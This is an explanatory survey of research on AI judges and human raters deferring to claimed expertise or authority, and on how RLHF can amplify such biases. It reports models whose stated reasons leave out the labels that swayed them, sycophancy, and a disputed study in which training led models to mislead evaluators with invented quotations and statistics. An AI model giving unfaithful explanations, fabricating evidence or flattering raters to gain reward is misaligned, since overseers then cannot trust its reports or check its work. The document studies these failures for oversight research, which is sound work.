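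On the factual questions, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by a net 18 points towards answers labelled as a human expert's when the alternative was labelled as coming from an unknown source. The shift was 7 points for answers labelled only as written by a human. GPT-4o therefore chose the answer labelled as an expert's about 59% of the time and the one labelled only as human about 54% of the time. The 11-point difference between the two shifts is the best available estimate of how much the claim of expertise added.

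These figures are rough because they come from 100 pairs. If every changed verdict moved towards the expert label, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point shift is about 10 to 26 points. If 30 verdicts moved towards the label and 12 moved away from it, the interval is about 6 to 30 points. Labels giving the author's gender had no consistent effect, with shifts of between −6 and +4 points across the judges and tasks. An 18-point shift is therefore far outside the noise, but a 7-point shift is not far outside it.

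The wording of the labels may also have contributed to the gap. The expert's answer was "written", while the unknown source's answer was "generated", which suggests a machine. Some of the gap may be a penalty for the unknown source, as in the experiments with people that had no unlabelled version. GPT-4o also reacted to labels unrelated to expertise. On the same factual questions, it shifted 30 points towards answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950.

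Marioriyad and colleagues report expert-label results only for GPT-4o, but they tested all six judges with labels describing the author as educated or uneducated. "Educated" is a much vaguer claim than a licence or a title. The table shows the results for creative texts, along with the judges' shift towards texts labelled as human rather than AI.

| Judge | Shift towards "human" | Shift towards "educated" | Reasons that mention education |
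| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Llama 3 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 | 25 | 74 | 13% |

A shift of 74 points means that Qwen3 chose the "educated" author's text 87% of the time. Gemma 3 reacted most to whether the author was human but only moderately to the author's education, so a judge's score on one of these tests is a poor predictor of its score on another.

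### Reasons that leave out the label

Each judge also gave a short reason for its verdict. GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label, although the label must have changed its choice on at least 18 of the 100 pairs to produce a net shift of 18 points. No judge mentioned the human or AI labels in more than about 2% of its reasons. A developer who checked for deference by reading the reasons would have found almost none.

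Education was a partial exception. On the factual questions, it appeared in 76% of Qwen3's reasons and 58% of Gemma 3's. On the creative texts, it appeared much less often for both models, even though Qwen3's verdicts shifted by 74 points.

A label mentioned in a judge's reasons may not have affected its verdict. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual questions, but its verdicts hardly shifted (−3 points). Swapping the labels shows their influence on verdicts, which can't be inferred from the reasons alone.

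The instructions may explain some of the judge's silence about the author's status. The judge had to give a brief explanation and consider correctness and clarity, so citing the author's status as a reason would not have fitted. This could also explain why the judges that Ye and colleagues tested were more open about citations, which a judge can present as a merit of the answer.

### False authority and reasoning models

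A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which might help it notice that an expert's claim is wrong. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller one derived from it, alongside three ordinary models. They added statements that gave false authority to a wrong answer, then measured how often the judge still chose the right one. The table shows accuracy on the tasks that used multiple-choice questions with ten options.

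| Subject | All five models, no statement | All five, false authority | DeepSeek-R1, no statement | DeepSeek-R1, false authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 61% | 47% | 94% | 91% |
| Chemistry | 55% | 39% | 91% | 78% |
| History | 68% | 51% | 69% | 52% |
| Psychology | 77% | 66% | 82% | 70% |

False authority hardly affected DeepSeek-R1 in maths, but it did about average damage in the other subjects. The smaller reasoning model did worse, falling from 61% to 29% in history. Reasoning alone therefore does not reliably protect against false authority.

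Wang and colleagues also used four sets of preference comparisons, treating the answer recorded as preferred in the data as the right one. On three, false authority changed average accuracy by no more than 2 points. On the fourth, accuracy rose from 66% to 74%, even though the authority statements supported the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that mentioning an expert may prompt the model to check the claim more thoroughly.

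This explanation doesn't fit the multiple-choice results. More thorough checking should have helped at least as much on those questions, where there are facts to check, but accuracy fell on all four subjects. The gain may also be partly noise. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same preference data without any added bias in four tests, and the averages ranged from 66% to 75%, with the lowest in the authority test. GPT-4o rose from 66% to 80% in that test, but it scored 76% to 80% in the other three with nothing added. DeepSeek-R1's rise from 68% to 81% is harder to dismiss, since its other scores without added bias were between 67% and 73%.

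### Students, residents and physicians

If models respond to expertise and not just to any suggestion, a physician's endorsement should influence them more than a student's. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested this in *Who Endorsed It?* on eleven open models, using exam questions in maths, law and medicine. After each question, they added one line saying, without any argument, that a particular kind of person thought the answer was, say, B. The models were answering the questions themselves, not comparing two answers, so this is indirect evidence about judges.

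The table shows how the endorsements changed the accuracy of one model, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on a set of medical questions. Without an endorsement, the model answered 54.3% correctly.

| Endorser | Endorsed the right answer | Endorsed a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
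| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The effect grew with the endorser's rank, but most of the increase came at the last step, from resident to certified physician. The model also did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when the student endorsed a wrong one, and at least four of the other ten models showed the same pattern on the same questions. These models may have treated a beginner's endorsement as evidence against an answer.

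The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is lower when a model puts most of its probability on one answer. Entropy fell by 0.26 when the physician was wrong but rose by about 0.1 when one of the others was wrong. A developer who used the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would therefore have been less likely to check these mistakes.

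Whether following the physician is a mistake depends on how often the physician is right. If the physician is right with probability p, endorsements change the model's accuracy by 38.1p − 35.6(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above about 48%. A real board-certified physician would presumably do better than that on a medical exam, so the model's deference would improve its answers as long as the label was true.

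Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. Their method can't really show this, because they read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave the options, without letting it write out its reasoning first.

### Authority roles and famous backers

Some developers have several AI models discuss an answer before judging it, and give them roles such as "expert". Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, studied how these roles affect the verdict. Two copies of GPT-4o or of DeepSeek-R1 spent twelve turns discussing which of two texts was better. The first had the role "General Public", and the second had one of nine authority roles. Choi and colleagues measured how often the first model's verdict matched the second's early verdict as the discussion went on.

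With GPT-4o on one set of tasks, agreement rose by an average of about 8 points by the fourth turn for expert roles (specialist, expert and attorney) and about 2 points for formal roles (judge, foreman and management). Choi and colleagues conclude that expertise matters more than formal position. The pattern is less consistent than they suggest, because the published figures for DeepSeek-R1 on the same tasks show an average rise of about 10 points for both groups.

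Agreement could also rise because of the arguments themselves, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with two "General Public" models, changing only the second speaker's role name. With DeepSeek-R1 on the same tasks, agreement rose from 85.0% to 98.8% when the second speaker was called "Expert", and from 93.8% to 98.8% when both were called "General Public". The "Expert" title lowered agreement at the start but made no difference by the fourth turn.

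Choi and colleagues interpret this as the expert model holding its position while the other model gives way. That differs from deference, because a model with no title gets just as much agreement in the end. This suggests that developers who call one judge an expert may mainly make that judge less responsive to the others.

Researchers also use AI models as judges when they have them code texts for analysis. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had a model choose which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. They added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed a plan. Either famous name shifted the result by about 13 points compared with the unknown name.

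The test used only one pair of plans, with 20 repeats for each name, so the result may not carry over to other plans. Rewording the question without changing its meaning had effects of a similar size, and sometimes larger (up to 28 points). A famous investor's support may also be real evidence that a business will succeed, because it brings money and attention, but it would be much weaker evidence that the plan was well written.

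### When the judge can't solve the question

Jurors seemed to rely more on an expert's credentials when they couldn't follow the testimony. Wang and colleagues think AI judges similarly defer to authority when they lack confidence about a factual question. In one chemistry example, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then switched to the one that the false authority supported.

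Their results across five models and four subjects partly support this. The more accurate a model was without the authority statement, the more often it kept its answer when the statement appeared (a correlation of about 0.84 across the 20 combinations). But an unsure model may change its answer on a second attempt even without the statement, and Wang and colleagues, unlike Ye and colleagues, did not repeat the test without it. Random changes affect the loss of accuracy less, and that loss was only weakly related to accuracy without the statement (a correlation of about 0.3 between higher accuracy and a smaller loss).

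The experiment by Mammen and colleagues avoids this problem because its method makes a model give the same answer every time unless the prompt changes. The models changed their answers most often in maths, which surprised Mammen and colleagues because the subject is so objective. But the models couldn't work out most of the answers, so it didn't help that maths is objective. Without an endorsement, they got only 18% to 36% of the maths questions right, which is close to guessing.

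A label should also matter more when two answers are about equally good, even if the judge understands both. If a label adds a fixed amount to one answer's score, it changes the verdict only when the judge would otherwise have preferred the other answer by less than that amount. This would explain why the average shift across all the labels Marioriyad and colleagues tested was larger for creative texts (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points).

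In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, false authority did more harm on factual questions than on preference comparisons. The difference may come from how hard the questions were. A simple explanation on Reddit and a specialised chemistry problem are both factual, but a judge is much more likely to be able to assess the first. Researchers could test this by asking a judge each question several times without labels, then comparing the effect of an expert label on questions it usually gets right with the effect on those it usually gets wrong.

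It is unclear whether AI judges defer more than people do. GPT-4o's 59% is close to the 58% for the physician label in the first study by Reis and colleagues, but the 58% comes from comparing different people's ratings of replies credited to a physician or a chatbot. Haverals and Martin tested people and AI judges on the same literary passages and found a larger bias in the AI judges, though their labels concerned human or AI authorship, not expertise.

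More capable judges can answer more questions correctly, so labels should sway them less often on the questions used in these experiments. Labels may still sway them on harder questions, including those that developers can't check.

### Warnings, examples and changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the effect of false authority: warning the judge not to trust a claim just because an expert made it, telling it to check its own reasoning for bias without saying what kind, and giving it five worked examples of how to ignore misleading authority. The table shows average accuracy for the five models on one set of preference comparisons and on the chemistry questions.

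| Condition | Preference comparisons | Chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No authority statement | 65% | 55% |
| False authority | 64% | 39% |
| False authority, with a warning | 66% | 53% |
| False authority, with a self-check | 65% | 55% |
| False authority, with worked examples | 78% | 51% |

All three methods recovered most of the lost accuracy in chemistry, though not for every model. DeepSeek-V3 scored 51% without the authority statement and 20% with it, and the warning raised that only to 24%. On the preference comparisons, accuracy had barely fallen, but the worked examples raised it 13 points above its original level.

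This improvement may be misleading. The authority statements always supported a wrong answer, and so did the expert in Wang and colleagues' worked example. A judge could therefore score well by rejecting the expert's answer, which always leaves the right one when there are only two options. This would be as mistaken as always following the expert. A better test would have the expert support the right answer half the time.

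Ye and colleagues instead asked models to look for bias in the material before judging it. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 each identified authority bias in 84% of the cases that contained it. The practical value of this check also depends on how often models wrongly flag genuine citations.

Mammen and colleagues gave models correct answers written in the style of either a professor or a high-school student, with no labels, and calculated the average difference in the models' internal activations. They then subtracted this difference while a model answered new questions. When a physician had endorsed a wrong answer, this brought the model's accuracy back towards its original level. Adding the difference instead made endorsements from less expert people more persuasive.

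The models had learned this difference from style alone, but removing it weakened the effect of a label. This suggests the models represent expert style and stated expertise in partly the same way, so a judge that defers to a title may also favour answers that merely sound expert. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have. It could also make a model ignore physicians who are right, and Mammen and colleagues report its benefits only for endorsements of wrong answers.

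## What does deference do to AI training and oversight?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot using a reward model fitted to raters' choices. This can turn a bias that is hard to notice in any one rater, such as a slight preference for answers that begin "As a clinical pharmacologist", into a visible habit of the chatbot.

### From ratings to rewards

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula that Miroyan and colleagues applied to leaderboard votes, with an answer's reward r in place of a system's strength. In its simplest form, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

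1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the gap in reward is therefore ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose a claim of expertise wins 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, and raters choose a right answer over a wrong one only 52% of the time. The claim then adds ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, to an answer's score, while being right adds 0.08. A wrong answer with the claim scores 0.12 higher than a right answer without it, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer the wrong answer 53% of the time.

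The 55% is hypothetical, since none of the experiments described so far measured the effect of a self-claim on its own. An average of 55% could come from a slight bias in every rater or a stronger bias in a few. If four raters in five ignored the claim and the fifth chose the answer containing it 75% of the time, the average would be 55%.

### From rewards to behaviour

A chatbot trained only to maximise reward could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard method therefore subtracts a penalty for changing the chatbot, and maximises

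average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the trained chatbot's probability of giving each answer and π₀ is the original chatbot's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π₀. A smaller β allows π to differ more.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this objective to study why chatbots agree with users who are wrong, but the mathematics applies to any feature that raters favour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. (The paper's β is the inverse of the β here, so 0.1 here is 10 there.)

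With β = 0.1, a claim worth 0.20 multiplies the odds of an answer by e², or about 7.4. If the original chatbot made the claim in 1% of its answers, the odds rise from 1:99 to 7.4:99, so the trained chatbot makes it in about 7%. Being right multiplies the odds by only 2.2, but right answers are common to begin with. If half the original answers were right, 69% are right after training.

The table shows how much the results depend on β. The second and third columns assume that claims are equally common in right and wrong answers. The last column assumes that claims appear only in wrong answers, but still in 1% of all the original answers.

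| β | Answers with the claim | Right answers | Right answers, if only wrong ones make the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3% | 60% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 69% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 83% | 70% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 98% | 11% |

If claims of expertise are equally common on right and wrong answers, their spread doesn't make the chatbot less accurate, but it later harms users, who trust answers with the claim more than the others for no good reason. In the last column, accuracy improves at first and then collapses, because a wrong answer with the claim earns the highest reward. Once the penalty is weak enough, the chatbot gives almost only answers of that kind. This case is extreme, but a chatbot that tends to bluff when it doesn't know the answer would be partway towards it.

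Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under weak training pressure, a behaviour spreads if answers that show it earn more reward on average than answers that don't, whatever the reason. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average, so even a behaviour that usually earns less can spread.

Repeating the training has the same effect as lowering β. A second round that starts from the trained chatbot, with the same reward and β = 0.1, would raise the share of answers containing the claim from 7% to 36%. This assumes raters still like the claim as much when they see it that often, and they may well tire of it.

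A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters. If a chatbot wrote 16 equally good drafts, each with a 1% chance of making the claim, the final answer would make it whenever at least one draft did, which is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15% of the time. This would be true whether raters preferred the claim 55% of the time or 51%. Real drafts differ in other ways, and a small bonus for the claim would often not change which one ranks first.

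### Where the chain could break

The calculation multiplies the original frequency of the claim, so a chatbot that never claims to be an expert would not start doing so. Real training also approximates the ideal solution, and rescaling the rewards changes the effect of a given β.

A rare claim also gives the reward model little to learn from. If 1% of answers contain it, about 2% of comparisons have it in exactly one answer. In a set of 10,000 comparisons that is about 200 pairs, and a true preference of 55% could easily look like 50% or 60%. A set of 100,000 would have about 2,000 such pairs, enough to show the preference clearly. The reward model may also exaggerate the preference, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models did with jargon.

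A developer can remove the bias from the reward, but only if someone has already identified and measured it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing. In the example where claims are equally common on right and wrong answers, the equivalent penalty subtracts 0.20 from the reward of every answer that claims expertise, which would keep the share at 1%.

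### Has this happened?

Good evidence supports parts of this chain for sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier findings that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, and that people in existing preference data were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's views. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a deployed model's deterioration on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. In Shapira and colleagues' own experiments, reward models favoured agreement over correction on a good share of prompts, and training then shifted behaviour in the direction the reward gap predicted.

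Agreeing with a user differs from claiming to be a pharmacologist, but raters could reward either for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward confident answers and penalise admissions of uncertainty, so chatbots learn to produce what looks like knowledge, including invented authors and journals. The paper reports no measurements of its own.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training could make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The reward came from either a model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments or one trained on leaderboard votes. In the other task, the small model wrote a program, and the reward depended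 on whether the program passed two simple tests, which stood in for the way people tend to check code.

Thirty-five freelancers then judged the story answers in three minutes each, with the story in front of them, and ten students judged the programs in ten minutes each. Approval rose much more than correctness, which barely changed. The table shows the rise in approval and how often people approved wrong answers.

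| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, imitated judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, leaderboard votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models learned to write in an expert style more than to claim expertise. In one example, a model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations that named researchers and gave economic statistics. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. Other arguments became more consistent after training, whereas the untrained model had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

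People tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activations. Their method worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model.

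### A flaw in the experiment

This result is much weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task were not given the story. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which by GPT-4o's estimate lacked the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. In their rerun, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and a reward model without the story could not have rewarded it for doing so.

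Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with leaderboard votes using a newer model that could read the whole story, and they gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story mattered. They repeated only this setting, and no people judged the answers. They also found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were cut off, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check.

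In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They also pointed out that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software.

The disputed design is still somewhat relevant to unverifiable answers, because a reward model without the story can't check an argument and can score it only on how it sounds. The experiment shows one way training can go wrong under those conditions, but not that commercial training resembles them. The model was also missing text, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result came from the reward model not having the story. The rerun suggests that training can improve accuracy a lot when both the model and the reward model have the evidence.

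Neither experiment counted claims of expertise, and there seems to be no published measurement of whether training makes chatbots claim expertise more often. Measuring this would take little work. Some developers of open models release versions from before and after preference training, and a researcher could ask both versions the same medical questions. If the share of answers containing a claim of expertise rose from 1% to 7%, roughly 200 answers from each version would usually be enough to detect the increase. The researcher would have to account for anything else the developer changed between versions, including any training against such claims.

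### Lay raters and better-educated raters

Raters who know more should reward correctness more, which makes a claim of expertise matter less. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, some with deliberate mistakes, in poor English or at half the usual length. They recruited 377 online workers to compare pairs of answers, and 20 "experts" to compare a smaller sample of 200 pairs.

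Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Multiplying an Elo gap by ln(10)/400 therefore converts it to a reward. The table shows the reward, calculated this way, for a fully correct answer over a flawed one of the same length.

| Flaw in the other answer | Online workers: reward for being correct | Online workers: chance of preferring the correct answer | Experts: reward for being correct | Experts: chance of preferring the correct answer |
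| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One minor factual error | 0.10 | 52% | 0.14 | 54% |
| Several minor errors | 0.34 | 58% | 0.79 | 69% |
| Several major errors | 0.38 | 59% | 1.55 | 83% |

The 52% in the hypothetical case is therefore realistic for an answer with one small mistake, such as an invented name or a wrong number. A claim worth 0.20 would more than offset such a mistake with either group. It would not offset several major errors, but even if the claim impressed both groups equally, the online workers would then prefer the correct answer only about 55% of the time, compared with 79% for the experts.

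These experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but did not specialise in the topics, and the questions did not require them to. For example, one answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, which most adults could recognise as bad advice. So the gap between the groups probably comes more from education or care than from the ability to verify. The online workers also rated a correct 50-word answer below a 100-word answer with several major errors. The two groups agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the experts' ratings are less certain because they judged so few pairs.

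### When users and clinicians notice different things

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied a subject where clinical training should matter more. GPT-5.6 replied to each of about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as "a licensed therapist". The friend version more often endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame. The therapist version did so less often, and more often suggested another way to see things.

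Ninety-four American adults then read one post each with its three replies. They did not know about the instructions or that an AI had written the replies. They rated the friend version 2.87 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, the therapist version 2.78 and the ordinary version 2.73. These differences could be due to chance. Two clinically trained annotators had coded some of the same replies, and the majority of lay raters spotted only 18 of the 30 endorsements that both annotators had marked.

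This shows that a developer could learn almost nothing from helpfulness ratings about how often a chatbot endorses a distressed person's version of events. The annotators recorded what each reply did, not which was better, so the result doesn't show that clinicians would have preferred the therapist's replies. Endorsement can also be right, for example when someone has been treated unfairly. The annotators agreed only moderately on whether a reply was an endorsement (kappa 0.40), so one expert's judgement would be an unreliable standard.

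The lay raters recognised the therapist version more often than chance but did not rate it as more helpful. Sounding like a professional did not raise the ratings here, though a label naming a licensed therapist might have.

An answer's source can influence specialists too, as it did the medical experts in the study by Shekar and colleagues, but specialists have other evidence to weigh against it.

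### What is a rater's judgement for?

Whether deference is a fault in a rater depends partly on what the developer wants from the rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they supply independent information about a fact or about what a community believes. Under the authority model, they represent the public and so have some right to decide how the system should behave.

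Coyne gives medication dosage as an example of a question for the evidence model. Whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on what the developer or the public prefers, so he thinks the raters should have expertise in the subject. A rater who picks the ibuprofen answer for its opening words provides no evidence about whether the dose is safe. The developer can already read those words and knows that no pharmacologist wrote them, which the rater may not know. The rating returns a false claim to the developer as if it were new information about the drug.

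Deference is also a mistake under the extension model, unless the developer wants its chatbot to pose as a pharmacologist. Coyne places the researchers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, under the extension model. They wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A similar check could catch raters who defer to false credentials, if the developer knows the right answers to the test questions.

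Under the authority model, raters who like a professional manner may be expressing a preference that counts. The public could reasonably have a say in whether chatbots should adopt such a manner. Whether a particular dose is safe is a different question, and raters can't answer both with the same click on "better". Coyne thinks unclear instructions lead raters to mix such roles, and suggests this is one reason they disagree so often.

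Coyne recommends separating the questions and choosing raters, instructions and checks to suit each one. For the ibuprofen answers, a developer might ask pharmacists whether the advice is right and ordinary users whether they can understand it. He admits that the developer must still decide how much weight to give each judgement.

Collecting separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language isn't enough if the same people give all of them. When Wu and Aji tried it, GPT-4's judgements improved, particularly on accuracy, but those of online workers did not improve significantly. A rater who doesn't know whether two drugs interact can't judge an answer about them any better because the form asks about accuracy separately. Developers who want evidence of accuracy should let raters leave that question blank when they don't know.

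### More raters

Developers often collect several ratings of the same answer, and more ratings help if people make different mistakes. If each of 11 raters has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer and their errors are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time.

When raters defer to claimed expertise, adding more raters can make the majority vote less accurate. Suppose a claim of expertise on the wrong answer lowers each rater's chance of choosing the right one to 45%. The majority of 11 raters is then right only 37% of the time. The raters may also agree closely with each other, in which case a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would not notice the problem.

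A panel of specialists should do better, because its members have their own knowledge and are less likely to fall below 50% accuracy. But specialists are expensive, so Wu and Aji gave theirs only 200 of 5,280 comparisons. A panel also can't correct a mistake that the whole field shares.

AI judges are cheaper than people, and in some ways they work well. The two that Chi and colleagues tested agreed with the clinical annotators about endorsement better than the lay raters did (kappas of about 0.64 and 0.41). But Mammen and colleagues found that AI models can defer to claimed expertise too, so a developer would need to test a judge for this before relying on it.

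### Debate between models

Another approach is to help ordinary evaluators judge the content through debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. Wen and colleagues cite two papers that tested debate on questions about long stories the judge could not read in full. The papers' titles summarize their main findings: *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (2023) and *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024).

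Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in the second of these experiments had several kinds of information for deciding whether an argument was right, unlike the reward model that saw neither the story nor any reply. If a debater can point to a passage in the story, the judge can rely on that passage instead of deferring to the debater. A debate about ibuprofen may offer nothing comparable, because each side can cite a pharmacology paper that the judge doesn't understand.

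Debate should still weaken a claim of expertise in two ways. When two copies of one model argue, neither has better credentials, and if one debater pretends to be a pharmacologist, its opponent has a reason to object. But credentials still seemed to influence the jurors studied by Cooper and colleagues after they heard an opposing expert. The judge may also reward the more skilful debater. Goldman's warning about quick, smooth replies applies especially to models that training has made more persuasive.

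Debate could make judges more accurate without making them rely less on the source. Researchers could test whether it reduces that reliance by giving a claim of expertise to one randomly chosen side and comparing how much the claim shifts verdicts when judges see a full debate versus only the two answers.

### AI-written critiques and tests

An AI-written critique lists possible mistakes in an answer. If the evaluator can confirm one of them, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a quotation missing from the cited page, they no longer need to rely on whoever wrote the answer. But if the only objection is that a drug interaction is more dangerous than the answer suggests, an evaluator who couldn't verify the answer can't verify the critique either, and accepting it just moves their trust from one AI system to another.

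That can still be an improvement, because a tester can measure how reliable the critic is. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. A flagged answer is then wrong 80% of the time, whatever expertise its author claims. But a critic tested on obvious mistakes may do much worse on convincing ones. If it flags only 30% of those, and still flags 20% of right answers, a flag raises the chance of a mistake from 50% to 60%.

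Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such aids, including debate, had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They mention a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. These errors matter most here, because an answer rated highly by people who couldn't check it is likely to contain mistakes they didn't notice.

An AI system can write tests for a program, and the evaluator can run them without trusting anyone's account of the code. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, programs that failed other tests often passed the three to five that evaluators wrote themselves. A larger and more varied set of tests would have caught more of these faulty programs. If developers used the same tests as the reward, they would have to keep other tests out of training, since training favours whatever passes the tests it uses.

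## Should claims of expertise be hidden from raters, checked or forbidden?

A developer who doesn't want the words "As a clinical pharmacologist" to decide a comparison could delete them before raters see the answer, check whether they are true, or train the chatbot not to write them. Hiding has been tested the longest, because scientific journals have experimented with it since the 1980s.

### One manuscript with and without its authors' names

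Journals ask researchers to review manuscripts in their own field. These reviewers can judge the content far better than the person with the ibuprofen question can, so they should have little need to rely on the author's name.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues tested this in *Nobel and novice* (2022), using a finance manuscript by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In three randomly assigned groups, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody, depending on the group.

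| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Reviewers recommended rejection about 26 percentage points less often when they saw Smith's name than when the paper was anonymous, and about 17 points more often when they saw Inoua's. The prominent author therefore received a bonus and the unknown one a penalty, two effects that Hovland and Weiss could not separate. Reviewers also agreed more that the data supported the conclusions when they saw Smith's name.

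Two other groups saw an author's name in the invitation. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew Inoua was the author when they accepted were less harsh than those who found out later, and not significantly harsher than those who reviewed the anonymous version. When evaluators choose what to read, as ordinary users do, those who see a label may not be typical.

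That study involved one manuscript and one laureate. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) covered 500 submissions to a computer-science conference. Two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and institutions, and up to two others could not. The analysis predicted whether a reviewer who saw the names would give a positive score, using the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of the paper's quality.

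Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive score by 1.63, being from a top university by 1.58 and being from a top company by 2.10. According to the fitted equation, a paper of average quality with none of the features in the analysis had about a 14% chance of a positive score, and an otherwise similar paper from a top company had about a 25% chance.

Some of this may not be deference. Two blinded reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores are a rough measure of quality. If well-known authors wrote better papers than those scores showed, reviewers who saw the names could have noticed the quality in the text, and the equation's estimate of the name's effect would still have included it. Those who saw the names also did so before choosing which papers to bid for. Huber and colleagues avoided differences in quality by using a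 single manuscript.

Very eminent names seem to matter more. Tomkins and colleagues counted authors as famous if they had three earlier papers at the conference and 100 publications overall, a much lower bar than a Nobel prize. They also describe an experiment by Okike and colleagues in which 119 reviewers assessed a fabricated surgery manuscript. Naming two past presidents of a surgeons' academy as the authors roughly tripled the odds of a favourable verdict. Smith's name also roughly tripled the odds of avoiding rejection, compared with no name.

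Studies of weaker signs of status have had mixed results. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts and varied the author's country and university. Neither made much difference. But *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* reports a clear effect of country at the journal *Functional Ecology*, which randomly assigned real submissions to blinded or unblinded review. Authors from richer and English-speaking countries did much better than others only when reviewers knew who they were. Perhaps people rely more on an author's background when they have a whole manuscript to judge and a real decision to make.

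### What hiding throws away

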